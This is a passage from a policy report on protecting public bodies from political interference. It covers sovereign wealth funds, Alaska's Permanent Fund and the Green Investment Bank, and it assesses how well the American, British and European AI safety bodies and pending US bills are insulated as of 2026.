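A government can also try to keep politicians out of individual decisions. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) covers 2,662 investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians involved in their management made 45 per cent of their investments at home, compared with 31 per cent for the others. Funds that relied mainly on outside managers made 8 per cent at home.

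The politicians' funds also seem to have bought at worse moments. Since many of the companies were private, Bernstein and colleagues looked at the price of listed shares in the same industry and country, relative to profits. In the year after a purchase, this ratio fell by an average of 2.6 per cent for funds with politicians and 0.8 per cent for funds without them, but rose by 2.5 per cent for funds with outside managers. This is only a rough measure of performance, but it fits the idea that politicians push funds towards fashionable industries.

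Bernstein and colleagues called the associations striking but said that they could not establish the cause. A government that wants its fund to support local companies will tend to put politicians on the board, and removing them would not change what the government wants. They also recorded each fund's management as of 2008, although some of the investments were made more than twenty years earlier. About half of the funds had stated aims such as developing the domestic economy or holding strategic assets, so buying at home was part of their mission.

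Politicians who are kept off a board can still give it orders. Ireland's law barred serving politicians from its pension reserve's commission, but the minister then obtained a new law that let him tell the commission what to buy. Norway's politicians decide how much of the country's fund the state may spend and leave the choice of shares to the central bank. This division is probably better, because politicians who can set the rules openly have less need to do so privately.

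### Published accounts and good marks

In 2008, 26 countries working with the International Monetary Fund agreed 24 voluntary standards for sovereign wealth funds, known as the Santiago Principles. The main aim was to reassure Western governments, which feared that foreign states would use the funds to buy companies for political reasons. Protecting the citizens of the countries that owned the funds was a secondary aim.

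The principles ask a fund to define its purpose publicly, publish relevant financial information and disclose how its managers are independent of its owner. A fund whose managers have little independence can meet the last of these by describing the arrangement accurately. Members of the forum that maintains the principles assess their own compliance. Bernstein and colleagues noted that comparable data on returns were still hard to find four years later. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, then the largest fund, published its total returns over 20 and 30 years but none for shorter periods.

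A fund's good score on a transparency index is informative only if a badly run fund would find it hard to get one. A lawyer can write a governance policy in a few weeks, whether or not anybody intends to follow it. Angola's sovereign wealth fund scored well on one such index while the president's son was its chairman and his business partner managed most of its money.

Outside scorers avoid the problem of self-assessment but still depend on what funds choose to publish. Global SWF, a consultancy, scores state-owned investors every year on 25 questions about governance, sustainability and resilience. It gave Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund 96 per cent in 2024. The fund earned this score by publishing much more than it used to, but its chairman is the crown prince, who runs the country, and a high score would not stop him from making the fund pay for something it should not.

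Publication works much better when outsiders can check the figures independently. A stock exchange can confirm how many shares a fund owns, and engineers in Gujarat could measure a chimney again after the auditor had left. But outsiders have no record they could use to check a fund's statement that its managers are independent.

### An outside guardian

The UK government set up the Green Investment Bank in 2012 to finance projects such as offshore wind farms, for which private money was scarce. A 2013 law fixed its green purposes. Ministers later decided to sell the bank, but official statisticians would have continued to count it as part of the public sector for as long as a statute controlled its purposes. Parliament therefore repealed the protection in 2016, and the government arranged a special share instead to answer objections in the House of Lords.

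A separate company run by five independent trustees holds the share. The company has no say in the bank's daily business and no claim on its profits, but nobody can change the bank's green purposes without the company's consent. Macquarie, an Australian financial group, bought the bank in 2017 in a deal worth £2.3 billion and renamed it the Green Investment Group.

The arrangement costs little and needs no yearly vote. The trustees can block a change, as the strict Senate did in the earlier example, and elections do not replace them.

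But the special share protects only the wording of the bank's green purposes. These include cutting greenhouse gas emissions and protecting the natural environment, but they set no requirements for how much the bank invests, in which country, or at what risk. The group has since expanded abroad, and it could comply with its purposes without financing the riskier British projects the bank was founded to support. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in 2018 that the special share gave little assurance about future investment in Britain's green economy. In 2021 the government opened a new state bank, partly to finance the same kind of projects.

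The group has remained green, but the share may have had little to do with it. Renewable energy was a growing and profitable business, and Macquarie bought the bank to expand in it. The share would be tested if the owner could make much more money from something else. A guardian with a veto over the size and location of the bank's lending might have protected its founding purpose better, but fewer buyers would have accepted such a veto and the price would have fallen.

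### A public with a stake

In 1976 Alaska's voters added a savings fund to the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's oil royalties must go into it, and the state may use the principal only for investments that produce income. Changing these rules takes two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters, but the legislature may spend the earnings by an ordinary vote.

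Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents part of the Permanent Fund's earnings as a yearly dividend, the same amount for each adult and child. The dividend was partly meant to give residents a reason to watch the fund, and they did. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent opposed letting the government spend some of the earnings on public services.

Alaska's budget depended on oil, and the price collapsed in 2014. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature and governor could set the amount each year, regardless of the formula in the law. A 2018 law then limited the state to taking about 5 per cent of the fund's value a year to cover both dividends and public services, but did not settle how to divide the money between them.

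Alaskans have argued about the division every year since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 partly by promising full dividends. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the old formula would have paid about $3,800. Paying the larger amount to some 630,000 people would have cost about $2.4 billion, well over half of what the state could take from the fund that year.

Nobody has spent the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund in nearly fifty years. The dividend was meant to protect the fund, but it has had less protection than the fund itself and has also put pressure on it. Governor Dunleavy has proposed taking more than the 5 per cent annual draw to pay larger cheques, and legislators have had to refuse. Voters with a stake in this year's payment do not necessarily want what is best for the people who will live in Alaska in 2060.

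The oil-rich Canadian province of Alberta, like Alaska, founded its savings fund in 1976, but without a constitutional lock or a yearly dividend. Its government stopped depositing oil revenue in 1987 and spent most of the fund's earnings for years. In 2024 Alberta's fund held about C$23 billion and Alaska's about US$80 billion. Alaska differs from Alberta in many other ways, and one pair of funds can't show whether the lock or the dividend made the difference. The lock more likely explains Alaska's steady deposits, because the legislature was not free to stop them the way Alberta's government did.

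A body that prevents disasters would find the dividend hard to copy, because preventing an accident does not produce money to share among citizens.

### The case against insulation

Harry Truman changed his mind about insulating agencies from the president. As a senator in the 1930s, he wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways and was well protected from the president, to regulate waterways too. Lewis quotes him as saying, "Transportation should be no political football." As president in the 1940s, he found that transport policy was split among agencies he could not direct, and he came to support a single department.

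Insulation mostly caused Truman coordination problems. A worse danger is that it preserves a purpose that was mistaken or no longer makes sense. The Interstate Commerce Commission gained control over long-distance lorry transport in 1935 and for decades kept out new competitors, which raised the price of shipping goods. Congress loosened the rules in 1980 but did not abolish the commission until 1995. An AI body might be just as wrong about which dangers matter, and insulation would protect its errors as well as its good judgements.

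There is also a democratic objection. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* argued that when a president controls an agency that does badly, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire", but they have no way to correct an agency whose leaders answer to nobody in particular. The majority added that commissions free of the president do not escape politics, and often just follow Congress more closely. Lewis reads the survival data the same way, and he worried that presidents could no longer deliver what people had elected them to do. The three dissenting justices answered that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, and asked why the central bank alone should be safe.

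The argument about blame is strong where failure is visible and there is time to recover. If a president's trade commissioners allow bad mergers, prices rise and voters can elect somebody else. The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe, because voters might not see that a president had weakened the safety tests until the disaster, and removing the president afterwards would not help the victims.

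But catastrophic-risk bodies are also the hardest to insulate safely. Legislators can tell fairly soon if an independent central bank is failing, because inflation is measured every month. They could not tell so soon whether an independent body was preventing AI disasters, so leaving its officials alone would be riskier.

Insulation can also leave a body with few outside supporters. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it neutral advice on new technology. The office had a statute, a governing board drawn equally from both parties, and a budget outside the president's control, but Congress was its only real user. Republicans won both houses in 1994 and wanted to show that they could cut Congress's own spending. Few people outside Congress defended the office, and it closed in 1995, although the law that created it remains in force.

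### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a body or a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. In principle this guards against outdated mandates, because legislators have to decide whether the purpose still makes sense. Colorado adopted sunset clauses for state agencies in 1976 and many other states followed, though about a dozen later dropped or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much work. Texas still reviews each agency roughly every twelve years and has abolished about 40 outright.

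Texas's record does not prove that the sunset clause closed agencies that would otherwise have survived. Some of the closed agencies were tiny, and Lewis's count shows that governments without sunset laws also close agencies quite often.

A sunset clause has a serious drawback for a safety body because it reverses the protection that deadlock gives to a statute. In the earlier example, an agency kept its policy at 7 on the scale of strictness, although the president wanted 1 and the House wanted 2, because the Senate, which wanted 8, refused to change the law. Under a sunset clause, policy would fall to 0 if the law were not renewed. The president would accept a renewal only up to 2, since anything stricter is further from 1 than 0 is. The Senate would have to accept that or get nothing, so policy would fall from 7 to 2 or less even if the same people stayed in office.

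Some supporters of sunset clauses want them to end programmes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recommends a federal sunset process because it thinks Congress should end or privatise as many programmes as possible. That is reasonable for someone who believes most agencies do harm, but it makes sunset clauses a poor way to protect a useful agency.

A scheduled review can check whether a body is keeping to its mission without threatening to close it. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, must have an outside review at least every five years, and it keeps operating whatever the reviewers conclude. But ministers can ignore the reviewers' advice. Founders could reduce this risk by requiring the legislature to vote on the recommendations by a set date, with the old mandate staying in force if the vote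 fails.

Legislators could also put an expiry date on the parts of a mandate that go out of date fastest, while making the body permanent. For example, a compute threshold could expire after three years and be replaced automatically by a stricter one, unless the regulator had set a new figure and published its reasons. Companies would have a reason to press for a review of the threshold, and the regulator could no longer avoid a decision by waiting.

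## How well today's AI bodies are protected

The US commerce secretary could rename, move or shrink the American AI centre with a memo, and the British prime minister could do the same to the AI Security Institute. The European Commission could abolish its AI Office through a reorganisation, but the Commission would still be legally required to enforce the rules the office applies. The table shows how the three bodies stood in early December 2026.

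| | American centre | British institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; part of NIST | No statute; part of the Cabinet Office | Commission decision of January 2024, plus tasks under the AI Act |
| Who writes its purpose | Commerce Department | Ministers | The Commission, and EU lawmakers through the Act |
| Who appoints and removes the head | Commerce Department | The government | The Commission |
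| Money | Up to $10 million for 2026, voted yearly | Roughly $80 million a year, and a share of £500 million | The Commission's budget, under a seven-year plan ending in 2027 |
| Power to demand models | None | None | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
| Duty to publish | None | None | A list of the riskiest models, but no test results |
| Scheduled review | None | None | Commission must evaluate the office by August 2028 |

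Accounts of the American centre's origin differ, but none attributes it to Congress. Fortune (2026) traces the first institute to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the present centre as the creation of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

British ministers changed the AI Security Institute's remit and moved it without a vote in Parliament, and they could replace its director or stop its reports in the same way. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a change in the institute's leadership in September and mentioned no role for Parliament. Until then Leung had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. That gave the institute a direct way to get its findings to the prime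 minister, but it would have made embarrassing findings awkward to publish.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a law would make the institute an arm's-length body and turn developers' voluntary agreements into legal duties. Two years later it is still part of a department. The current bill is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers may strengthen it to cover loss of control and the reporting of near misses. The announcement does not propose giving the institute a legal footing or the power to demand models.

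The European Commission can by itself change the decision that created the EU's AI Office, but the office's enforcement powers come from the AI Act. The Act requires the Commission to entrust enforcement to the office, yet leaves it free to organise its own departments, so a Commission that disliked this work could leave the powers unused. The main change in 2026 was the start of fines in August, a year after developers' duties began.

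### Four American bills

Members of Congress have tried before to put the centre into law. In September 2024 the House Science Committee passed *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had endorsed, but the bill went no further. In June 2026 the committee voted unanimously for a successor bill by Jay Obernolte, which would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment, which he withdrew because nobody yet knew the right figure.

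Three other texts from 2026 would do parts of the same job.

| Bill | Who runs the office | Money authorised | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act (April) | Director of NIST, or a designee | $10 million, for 2027 only | Nothing |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (June) | Director chosen by the commerce secretary | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act, a draft (June) | Director chosen by the commerce secretary | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Publish safety reports, report accidents, accept audits by licensed outside verifiers |
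| FRONTIER Act (July) | New under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary | None | Much the same, and obey emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model |

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as part of the framework in their earlier draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. No full House vote on any of the four has been reported, and any that have not become law will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

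The Senate has no agreed bill either. In September senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026), but two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has since published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026), so the next proposal may look quite different.

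The delay might turn out to be useful, because a statute protects whatever purpose it contains. The 2024 bill aimed to ensure American leadership in the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) omits those words and gives the centre's purpose as ensuring leadership in research, development and evaluation. Passing it would write the administration's redirection into law. The bill requires evaluations and lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the risks to test for. It does not list loss of control, though the director could study it.

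### If a government wants less testing

A statute would stop a hostile commerce secretary from closing the centre, and agencies with statutes have lasted longer. But the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text offered at the June session, leaves the secretary other ways to weaken it. The secretary picks the director, who has no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The centre must evaluate models, but it doesn't have to publish the results, and the text sets no minimum number of evaluations, so a few light tests a year would probably be enough.

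The whole section also expires five years after it becomes law. If Congress passed it early in 2027, anyone who wanted to end the centre's legal protection in 2032 would only have to block a renewal. The centre could continue after that, but with the same legal status it has today.

Two of its clauses would help. One gives the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and allows the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council, so a later administration could not lawfully shut the centre out of that process. The other requires the secretary to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals and metrics. That report would be much more useful if it had to state how many models the centre had tested, and for which dangers.

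*Trump v. Slaughter* probably prevents Congress from protecting the FRONTIER Act's under secretary from being fired, because that official would write rules and license verifiers. Congress might be able to protect the director proposed in the June bill, who would have no regulatory power, but the bill includes no such protection.

The Office for Budget Responsibility is a better model for Britain than any of the American texts. It is set up by statute, and the chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. A similar rule for the AI Security Institute would give MPs a chance to ask why a director was leaving. A government with a solid majority could still repeal the rule, but only in public and over several months.

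### Raids on money and extra duties

The June bill only authorises the $20 million, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a yearly spending law. At the $300,000 per specialist assumed earlier, $20 million would pay for 66 people and $100 million for 333. The bill lets the centre pay as many as 15 technical experts up to the vice president's salary, which would help it compete for a few good people. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove that cap, but withdrew it too.

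The FRONTIER Act would put its new office in an even weaker position. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions and gives it no money or special hiring powers, although the office would have to write most of its rules within 180 days. The bill never mentions the existing centre. A later secretary could meet every legal requirement with just an under secretary and two assistants.

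In Britain, the most useful financial protection would be a separate budget line for severe-risk testing, which shares the Budget's new money with other work. A separate line would also suit the European office, whose enforcement staff compete for money with the rest of the Commission.

Adding duties would be an easier way to squeeze safety work than cutting the budget. The Great American AI Act draft gives the centre at least 17 duties, from methods for labelling synthetic images to faster adoption of AI standards in farming and health care. The draft also contains a good definition of catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime without oversight or escaped control. Developers and auditors would have to work with that definition, but the centre's five listed purposes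 do not mention it, though adding it would take only one line.

The Commission created the European office both to encourage AI research and use and to enforce the rules. In November 2025 it proposed that the office also supervise many AI products built on their developers' own models. Each extra job may be sensible, but the Commission, like British ministers, should publish how many people still work on the most severe risks.

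The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) builds a competing duty into the safety verdict by having verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths amount to an expected loss of $1 billion. If the model's expected benefits are $50 billion, it passes, even if a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk. Weighing benefits is reasonable, but verifiers should also check whether the developer skipped inexpensive precautions.

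### If a developer withdraws access

Neither of the bills devoted to the American centre would let it require a company to submit a model for testing. The June text makes testing depend on a "voluntary agreement", and the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) rules out forcing any company to share data. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected to this kind of arrangement in a September letter to senators, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory independent audits.

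Under the June text, access also comes with restrictions. Without a company's consent, the centre could not publish information the company had provided, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. It is unclear whether the results of testing a borrowed model would count as such information. If they did, developers could stop the centre from publishing unfavourable results, and if the FRONTIER Act also passed, the under secretary might be unable to base an emergency order on the centre's own findings.

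One argument for the bargain is that companies will lend more if they do not fear that what they lend will be used against them. American aviation has a similar confidential scheme, which largely spares pilots penalties for mistakes they report themselves. But the aviation regulator can also inspect any airline without asking permission, while the AI bill offers similar confidentiality but no such inspection power. An exception for imminent danger to life would address the most serious part of this gap.

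The institute began testing the latest models in October. The Cabinet Office said this followed work with developers and the US government. If either refuses access again, British law gives the institute no way to require it.

The European Commission can demand access, but the EU AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A developer that used a powerful model only inside its own American laboratories, for instance to build the next one, would be largely out of reach. The FRONTIER Act, an American bill that has not passed, would give the strongest protection against the danger in the British directors' November letter. It would require developers to assess models before using them internally, and emergency orders could cover internal use.

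### If the person in charge is corrupt

The FRONTIER Act would give a great deal of power to one under secretary of commerce, who would license verifiers, receive unredacted safety reports and advise on emergency orders. According to the LessWrong post, the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce, but the bill lets the secretary appoint this one without confirmation. A Senate hearing would bring out a nominee's financial ties to developers, though it would not catch every dishonest nominee.

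The bill's controls on verifiers are much better. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. They would lose their licence if models they approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had reported the problem and recommended a fix. That would give verifiers a reason to be strict, which Gujarat's auditors lacked. But the penalty depends on somebody discovering the mistake, and the under secretary would decide whether to impose it. Developers would still choose and pay the firms that audit whether they follow their own safety plans, although neither could have any other financial interest in the other.

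Staff are often the first to notice a corrupt superior. The American Leadership in AI Act would let employees and outsiders anonymously report breaches of scientific integrity at the centre, which would partly make up for what the Commerce Department deleted from its policy in August. The June bill has no such channel. The Great American AI Act draft protected whistleblowers at AI companies, but the FRONTIER Act leaves out this protection, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post. Without it, an engineer who told the government that a developer had paid a bribe for a licence could lose their job.

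European procedures protect better against excessive punishment than against favours. A company can challenge a fine in court, but if an official quietly decides not to open a case, usually nobody has both the knowledge and the standing to object. The scientific panel that advises the office helps somewhat, because its members can formally alert it to a dangerous model.

### If the technology changes

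The June bill handles technical change fairly well. The centre would have 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers, based on their characteristics and abilities, and could update it later without a new law. The British institute's remit is even broader.

The FRONTIER Act appears to contain a drafting mistake. The under secretary must set the Act's computing threshold so that the law covers the models that present catastrophic risk, and must take improvements in efficiency into account. Such improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill allows the under secretary only to raise it. Replacing "increase" with "change" would fix this. The bill also requires a review of the threshold every two years, with a published explanation, which the EU's rules lack.

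### Whether several bodies insure each other

If one country's body drifts from its mission, others may keep doing the work. This happened to some extent in 2026, when the British institute was publishing on what leading models could do while the American centre had reportedly been ordered to stop.

This insurance is worth less if the bodies tend to fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three has a one in three chance of abandoning serious testing over the next decade. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent. Now suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance of a shared shock that stops all three, and that without the shock each has an independent one in six chance of failing. Each body still has a one in three chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is about 20 per cent.

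The September access dispute was a shock of this kind, since a White House request stopped British testers from seeing models from two companies. Nearly all the leading developers are American. Evaluators also share methods, and several use the same British testing software, so a flaw in it could mislead them all.

The bodies can't fully replace one another. If the United States stopped testing, a British report could still warn the world about a model, but only the US government could easily make an American developer withdraw it everywhere. Having several bodies therefore protects knowledge fairly well but enforcement poorly. Finance ministries might also treat a foreign institute as a reason to cut their own.

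Governments could strengthen this protection. The June bill would let the American centre share information and exchange staff with similar bodies in friendly countries. If these bodies routinely shared their test results, an official who wanted to suppress a finding would need cooperation from abroad. American law would have to allow the centre to share confidential company information, and the bill does not clearly do so.

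A country can also have several bodies of its own. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that a 2026 executive order assigned the classified measurement of AI hacking abilities to a group including the Treasury, the National Security Agency and NIST. If the centre weakened, some of that work would probably continue, but out of public view and without much attention to loss of control.

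American states are another backup, and the FRONTIER Act would weaken it. The bill would stop states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for the most advanced models, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it would also displace laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers reasonably object to following fifty sets of rules. But if Congress replaced the state laws with an unfunded federal office, and a later secretary neglected it, the states could not step in without another act of Congress. A clause restoring their powers whenever the federal office missed its deadlines would give companies a reason to want that office properly funded.
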